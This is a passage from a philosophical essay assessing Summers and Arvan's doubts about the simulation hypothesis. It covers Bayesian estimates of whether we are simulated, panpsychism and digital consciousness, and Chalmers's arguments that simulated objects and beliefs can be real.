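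Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, does a similar calculation. He gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that civilizations run simulations containing conscious people, and that they never do. The probability that we live in the unsimulated world is then

1/2 + 1 / (2 × (N + 1)),

where N is the number of simulated worlds if there are any. This is always a little more than one half, so Kipping concludes that 50 percent is the most generous probability that the simulation hypothesis can have. But that limit comes from the even odds he starts with. Someone who began with 90 percent confidence that such simulations exist would end up almost 90 percent confident of living in one.

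### Does our existence favor a crowded world?

In both calculations, our existence is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. The self-indication assumption counts it as evidence for hypotheses on which more people have evidence like ours. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, illustrates this assumption with a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if tails. If you wake up knowing only this, the assumption gives heads a probability of about one in a million, while its main rival leaves the probability at one half.

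In the example with 50 percent credence in substrate independence, there are 10,001 people with experiences like ours for every unsimulated one if substrate independence is true, and only 1.005 if it is false. The rule weights the two possibilities by these numbers, which raises the probability that you are simulated from 50 percent to about 99.98 percent. Even if you began with 1 percent credence in substrate independence, you would end up about 99 percent sure that you are simulated.

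Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, gets a similar result by asking what you should expect if you are not simulated. Suppose that, in that case, there is a 90 percent chance that no simulated people like you exist and a 10 percent chance that a hundred exist for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is ten to one, and Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated must then be at least ten to one.

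These disagreements depend on what you would think about digital consciousness if you learned for certain that you were not simulated. In the 50 percent calculation, learning this should reduce your credence in substrate independence from one half to about one in ten thousand, because if substrate independence were true, you would almost certainly have been simulated. Under the self-indication assumption, your credence would return to one half. Thomas's argument also requires you to still think there is a fair chance of many simulated people. Carlsmith defends the self-indication assumption, but he thinks that someone who takes simulation arguments seriously can reject that requirement.

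The rule is controversial. It would let you become almost certain that computers can be conscious without studying a brain or a computer, merely because there would be more people if they could. Carlsmith considers this kind of presumption the most prominent objection to the rule, but suggests we may have to accept it because the rival rule has worse problems. He also says that the self-indication assumption leads to certainty that the universe is infinite, and that its reasoning runs into trouble in infinite universes. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) finds the arguments for the rule flawed or at best inconclusive. I would not base a belief in the simulation hypothesis on this rule. But if the rule is right, the doubts Summers and Arvan raise about substrate independence barely lower the probability that we are simulated, unless they amount to near certainty that substrate independence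 is false.

### Sim blockers

Chalmers calls anything that would prevent simulated people from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones a "sim blocker". His list includes extinction, lack of interest, the impossibility of conscious sims, a shortage of computing power, and moral scruples about creating conscious sims. His version of the simulation argument allows for all of these, so Summers and Arvan's case against digital consciousness supports one of the alternatives in his conclusion, and their argument about motives supports another. As Chalmers says of Godfrey-Smith's doubts, giving reasons to favor one alternative is not the same as rejecting the conclusion.

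In a draft paper, *Zombies in the Basement?*, Barta (2024) denies that our being conscious is evidence for or against our being simulated, even if substrate independence is false. We know that we are conscious, but if we were simulated, what we take for carbon brains would really be silicon. Barta therefore thinks that the view that only simulated brains are conscious deserves as much weight as the view that only unsimulated brains are, and that the two cancel out. This argument works only if the two views are equally plausible. Summers and Arvan at least propose a reason why unsimulated brains might be special, and Barta has no comparable reason to favor simulated ones.

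Chalmers imagines someone who is fairly sure of the blockers, giving only a 10 percent chance that conscious, humanlike sims are possible and only a 10 percent chance that unsimulated people would create many of them. If these are independent, there is still a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims, which he thinks is enough to take the simulation hypothesis seriously.

They may not be independent. A civilization that knew its simulated people could suffer would have a moral reason not to create them, so the true figure could be lower than 1 percent. But it would have to be far lower to count as immeasurably small.

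## Second doubt: whether life in a simulation would deceive us

Most people would say that if we are brains in vats, nearly everything we believe about the world is false. Chalmers disagrees, and Summers and Arvan direct their second doubt at his view.

### Why a simulated world might be real

Chalmers starts with three hypotheses about our world. The first is that a level of computation lies beneath physics, so that particles consist of bits much as molecules consist of atoms. The second is that beings outside physical space and time created everything within them. The third is that our minds are also outside physical space but perceive it and act on it, roughly as Descartes believed. We cannot rule out any of these hypotheses, but none of them implies that there are no tables. If physicists found bits beneath electrons, we would conclude that electrons consist of bits. Similarly, people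 who believe God made the world still believe they have hands.

Chalmers then combines the three hypotheses and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. He argues that this describes the situation of a lifelong brain in a vat, since the brain is outside the simulated space, a computer produces the simulated physics, and somebody created the simulation. On his view, anyone who accepts one description should accept the other. Our hands and tables would still exist if the combined hypothesis were true, so they would also exist if we were brains in vats.

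One might object that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could also turn out to underlie real physics. If it did, it would not matter what hardware ran it or whether anyone meant it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must cause our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation.

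The brain may seem deceived because we describe its beliefs in our own words. If it thinks "I am in Tucson" while its vat is in New York, its word "Tucson" refers to the simulated city it has known all its life, and it may well be there. Chalmers does not extend this to someone envatted only yesterday. If that person now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino, they still mean the Las Vegas outside the simulation, so they are wrong about where they are.

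### Two earlier criticisms

Summers and Arvan build on two critics of Chalmers. Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, grants that virtual objects exist and asks about words whose reference, unlike that of "Tucson", does not shift inside a simulation. Chalmers thinks that "friend", "action" and "envatted" mean the same inside a simulation as outside it. A lifelong brain in a vat who thinks "I am not envatted" then seems to be right about the simulated world and wrong about the world outside. Hanley suspects that "desert" and "city" also keep their meaning. If so, it is unclear whether a brain whose vat is in Tucson is right to believe that it is not in a desert city.

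We could reply that all such words refer only to things with the kind of structure found in the speaker's own world. Hanley answers that the outer world might also consist of bits, in which case our words would refer to things there too. He describes three situations: you are not envatted and do not consist of bits, you are envatted but do not consist of bits, or you are envatted and consist of bits. The problem arises in the third, and you can't tell from experience which situation you are in.

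Summers and Arvan mainly conclude from this that we cannot tell the three situations apart. That alone does little to undermine Chalmers's view, because he agrees and argues that most of our beliefs are true either way. His answer about the desert city is that your brain can be there when you are not. Similarly, if Descartes were right about minds, an angel might notice that your mind was not in the sunshine, but it would be wrong to infer that you were not in the sunshine. The belief that you are not envatted is harder to defend, but it is a single belief about the underlying nature of your world.

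In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, the other critic, Stoljar, finds an inconsistency between Chalmers's dualism and his structuralism about the physical world, the view that we pick out physical things by their roles in a pattern of causes and effects. A photon, for example, is whatever does what photons do in physics, so a pattern of bits could be one. The conflict arises if one of these roles is to cause experiences. If "square" meant "having the property that normally causes experiences of squareness", then the existence of square things would guarantee that there are experiences. But Chalmers's zombie argument for dualism requires that a world with squares and no experience be conceivable.

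In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers replies that he does not hold the simple view. He thinks we also pick out spatial properties by how things move and interact, and that something could play those roles in a world without experience. He adds that the concepts that matter to the argument for dualism, those of theoretical physics, leave experience out altogether.

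This reply removes the contradiction, but Summers and Arvan's argument does not depend on one. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers says that he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. A computer may create a table by copying a table's structure, but copying a person's structure may not be enough to create someone who feels anything.

### Would you be alone?

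The argument from panpsychism relies on this difference. If panpsychism is true and digital people have no experiences, a brain in a vat may be the only conscious being in its world. Its friends and its dog would be programs that behaved as if they felt something. Summers and Arvan conclude that its beliefs about what others think, feel and suffer would be false. They add that most of its ethical beliefs would arguably be false too, because a being without consciousness plausibly has no moral status.

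Chalmers made an exception for this case in his original essay. He noted that in *The Matrix*, each friend you seem to have is another envatted person, so your beliefs about their minds are mostly correct. He stayed neutral about whether programs such as the film's Agent Smith are conscious. Summers and Arvan claim only that isolation is "entirely possible" for a brain in a vat. They are right, but being envatted does not entail being isolated, and the envatted people in the film that gives their section its title are not isolated.

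Chalmers offers a calculation about simulations in general that bears on whether someone in a vat would be alone. If one simulation contains a billion conscious people, and a million others each contain one conscious person and 999,999,999 zombies, then solitary simulations are a million times as common, but only about one conscious person in a thousand lives in one. Shared simulations would also suit people who run vats, since each brain would provide convincing company for the others. But someone who wanted to try out an ancestor's life might well have a world to themselves, as in a single-player video game.

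But you could have company and still be wrong about almost everyone. If a thousand visitors shared a simulated Earth with eight billion digital people, none of the visitors would be alone, but nearly all their beliefs about what strangers feel would be false. The problem is harder still with animals, because it is hard to see why anyone would grow a brain for every simulated chicken. Even in a world like the film's, a person who gave up meat to prevent suffering might have prevented none. The point about shared simulations therefore doesn't answer this part of the argument.

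Its other premise is less secure. The first doubt was that digital people would have either no experiences or incoherent ones, and the argument about isolation covers only the first possibility. If your neighbors had incoherent experiences, you would not be the only conscious being, and you might have duties to them, though it would be hard to know which. Chalmers also suggests that some mental states may consist entirely in what they do. A digital friend might then really remember your birthday without feeling any affection, and Chalmers thinks it arguable that such states could support a good deal of social life.

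The claim about ethics goes too far. Cruelty would still be wrong if you were alone in a vat. Your only mistake would be thinking that a particular act had hurt someone. And since you could not tell that your neighbors felt nothing, it would still be reckless to treat them as if they felt nothing.

In his original essay, Chalmers played down the problem by pointing out that we can doubt whether other people are conscious even if we are not in a simulation. But simulations add another reason for doubt. Chalmers later acknowledged, in his reply to the philosopher Grace Helton, that makers who wanted to avoid causing suffering might fill their worlds with zombies. He thinks the laws of nature probably rule out zombies that work just as we do, but he is not certain.

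Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, explains why the defense of simulated tables does not carry over to minds. A train is something that runs on tracks and carries passengers, so anything in a simulation that does this is a train, but joy is not just a way of behaving. Helton imagines a brain whose companions are gigantic look-up tables, programs that match each situation to a stored response and have no thoughts or feelings. The brain would be wrong about its companions and also about much of politics, religion and art, because many of our beliefs about these subjects are partly about what people think and want. Chalmers doubts that anyone could build such look-up tables, because the number of possible situations grows explosively. Summers and Arvan do not need them, because their digital people could have detailed simulated brains and still feel nothing.

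### The greenness of grass

The other argument starts from panqualityism. On the version Summers and Arvan describe, grass has the quality of greenness as well as reflecting certain wavelengths of light, and we see it correctly only if we see that quality. They reason that if a digital brain lacks the physical features that consciousness requires, digital grass may lack the features that greenness requires. An envatted person who looks at a digital lawn and thinks it is green would then be mistaken. They compare this with the end of *The Matrix*, when the hero sees that his surroundings are computer code.

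Panqualityism alone does not support this, because greenness could be a basic quality even if grass lacks the green we experience. Grass and tomatoes consist of the same kinds of particles, so if the qualities belong to the particles, any difference in quality between grass and tomatoes has to come from how the particles are arranged. The arrangement in a leaf need not have the quality we experience when we see the leaf, because the light that reaches our eyes carries information about the leaf's surface but not the quality itself.

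Panqualityists tend to think that the qualities we are aware of are inside the head. If so, ordinary grass, like simulated grass, may lack the greenness we experience, and being in a vat would not make us more mistaken than we already are. So Summers and Arvan need the stronger view that ordinary objects have the very colors we see.

Summers and Arvan also suggest that Chalmers contradicts himself, saying that he proposed panqualityism as a "Hegelian synthesis" to solve the problems of panpsychism. But the synthesis in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* is panpsychism itself, and Chalmers rejects panqualityism, so the argument about grass cannot show that he contradicts himself.

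### Two readings of "red"

Summers and Arvan consider a defense of Chalmers that draws on semantic externalism, the view that what a word means can depend on the speaker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam illustrated this view with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets called their liquid "water" and thought of it the same way. But the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so someone on Twin Earth who pointed at a river and said "that's water" was right.

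By the same reasoning, a lifelong brain in a vat uses "green" for a feature of simulated surfaces, and simulated grass has that feature. An externalist could even say the same about "pain". If you have only ever applied the word to digital people, perhaps it refers to the digital state they are in when they groan, in which case it is true that they are in pain.

Summers and Arvan answer that words for qualities have two readings. If Jones is a digital person, "Jones sees the red sign" is true on a structural reading, which means that simulated light of a certain wavelength reached Jones's simulated eyes and had the usual effects. On a qualitative reading, the sentence means that Jones has an experience like the one you have when you look at something red, which is false if Jones has no experiences. They conclude that Chalmers is "half-right and half-wrong". The simulation hypothesis describes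 the underlying nature of our world, as he says, but depending on which reading we choose, it is also a skeptical scenario.

The qualitative reading assumes that a word can refer to a private experience, which Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned. He imagined writing "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist cannot check that today's sensation is the same as last week's, so whatever seems right will be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that we cannot speak of "right" here. Summers and Arvan reply that externalists cannot accept this argument. People on Twin Earth always used "water" for XYZ, even before they knew enough chemistry to check. The diarist may likewise be using "S" for the same sensation every time without being able to confirm it.

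They claim only that Wittgenstein's argument fails if externalism is true, which is enough to answer an objector who relies on externalism. Their reply leaves open what makes two sensations the same. Two samples of water are the same substance because they share a chemistry. Panpsychists can say that experiences also have real natures, which two experiences may share, but a follower of Wittgenstein would ask how the diarist's "S" came to stand for one such nature rather than another.

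The verdict that Chalmers is half right doesn't fit minds or colors very well. In his original essay, Chalmers lists "experience" among the words that do not shift their meaning as "water" does. If you believed that a digital person without experiences was in pain, he would say that your belief was false, not that the person was in pain in some simulated sense of "pain". Summers and Arvan are therefore rebutting a defense that he had already declined to use. He could grant them more than half of their point about minds, though he grants less about colors.

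### What Chalmers can accept

Chalmers explains his view of color in a later reply to the philosopher Terry Horgan, who thinks that a brain in a vat is wrong about its surroundings because it attributes to them properties, especially spatial ones, that they do not have. Chalmers answers that our experience does present objects as having simple, intrinsic colors, which he calls "Edenic" because objects would have had them in the Garden of Eden. Objects in a simulation lack these colors, but so do apples in an unsimulated world, as science showed long ago, and we are still right to call apples red. By "red" we mean whatever property plays the role of redness, which could be a way of reflecting light or a digital property.

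He treats space the same way. We experience it as a fixed container that obeys Euclid's geometry. According to relativity, space is neither fixed nor Euclidean, but the basketball player Michael Jordan is still more than six feet tall.

Chalmers's Edenic colors are close to what Summers and Arvan mean by their qualitative reading. He agrees that on this reading simulated grass is not green, but he denies that this makes the ordinary belief false or that a simulation is any worse than an unsimulated world. He would be wrong about the comparison if grass outside simulations really had the greenness we see, because only unsimulated people would then see colors as they are. Even so, someone in a simulation could tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, and would be wrong only about what the color was like in itself.

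How much the argument about minds damages Chalmers's position depends on what he set out to show. In his reply to Schwitzgebel and Susan Schneider, he distinguishes global skepticism, on which we might be wrong about almost everything, from local skepticism, on which we might be wrong about some things. His book *Reality+* argues mainly against global skepticism. Schneider suggests that a superintelligent AI might have built our world to deceive us. Chalmers answers that such an AI might want to deceive us without succeeding, and that if it believes it has fooled us about whether tables exist, it has made a philosophical mistake.

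Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, worries about simulations that are too small for our beliefs to be true. They might contain only one city, or have started ten years ago, or consist mostly of "mock-up sprites" with no real experiences. He thinks that if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance that our world is like this. He tentatively suggests figures of 10, 50 and 90 percent.

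Chalmers replies that small worlds are hard to fake. Suppose that only New York exists and that he remembers a long video call from there with Schwitzgebel in California. Something had to produce Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and Chalmers thinks this would take nearly a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers talk to, and of the people those people talk to, until the simulation includes billions. He still allows at least a one-in-ten chance that our world is small if it is simulated.

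This is a good argument that the people we deal with would be simulated in detail, but it does not show that they would feel anything. If Summers and Arvan are right about digital people, a simulation could include all eight billion human brains in full detail and contain only one mind. Chalmers acknowledges that if convincing characters without consciousness are possible, they would cast more doubt on our knowledge of other minds than on our knowledge of the physical world.

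So Chalmers can accept the argument from panpsychism as a conditional: if digital people feel nothing and you are the only brain attached to your world, your beliefs about other people's experiences are false. He would count this as local skepticism, because your house, your street and the distance to the Moon would be as you think they are. Summers and Arvan call the scenario "substantially" skeptical, and whether that is fair depends on whether we judge by the number of false beliefs or by their importance. Most of your beliefs about the physical world would still be true, but you would be wrong that anyone had ever loved you. Chalmers agrees that this would be very bad for most people, more because there would be no other minds than because we wouldn't know it.
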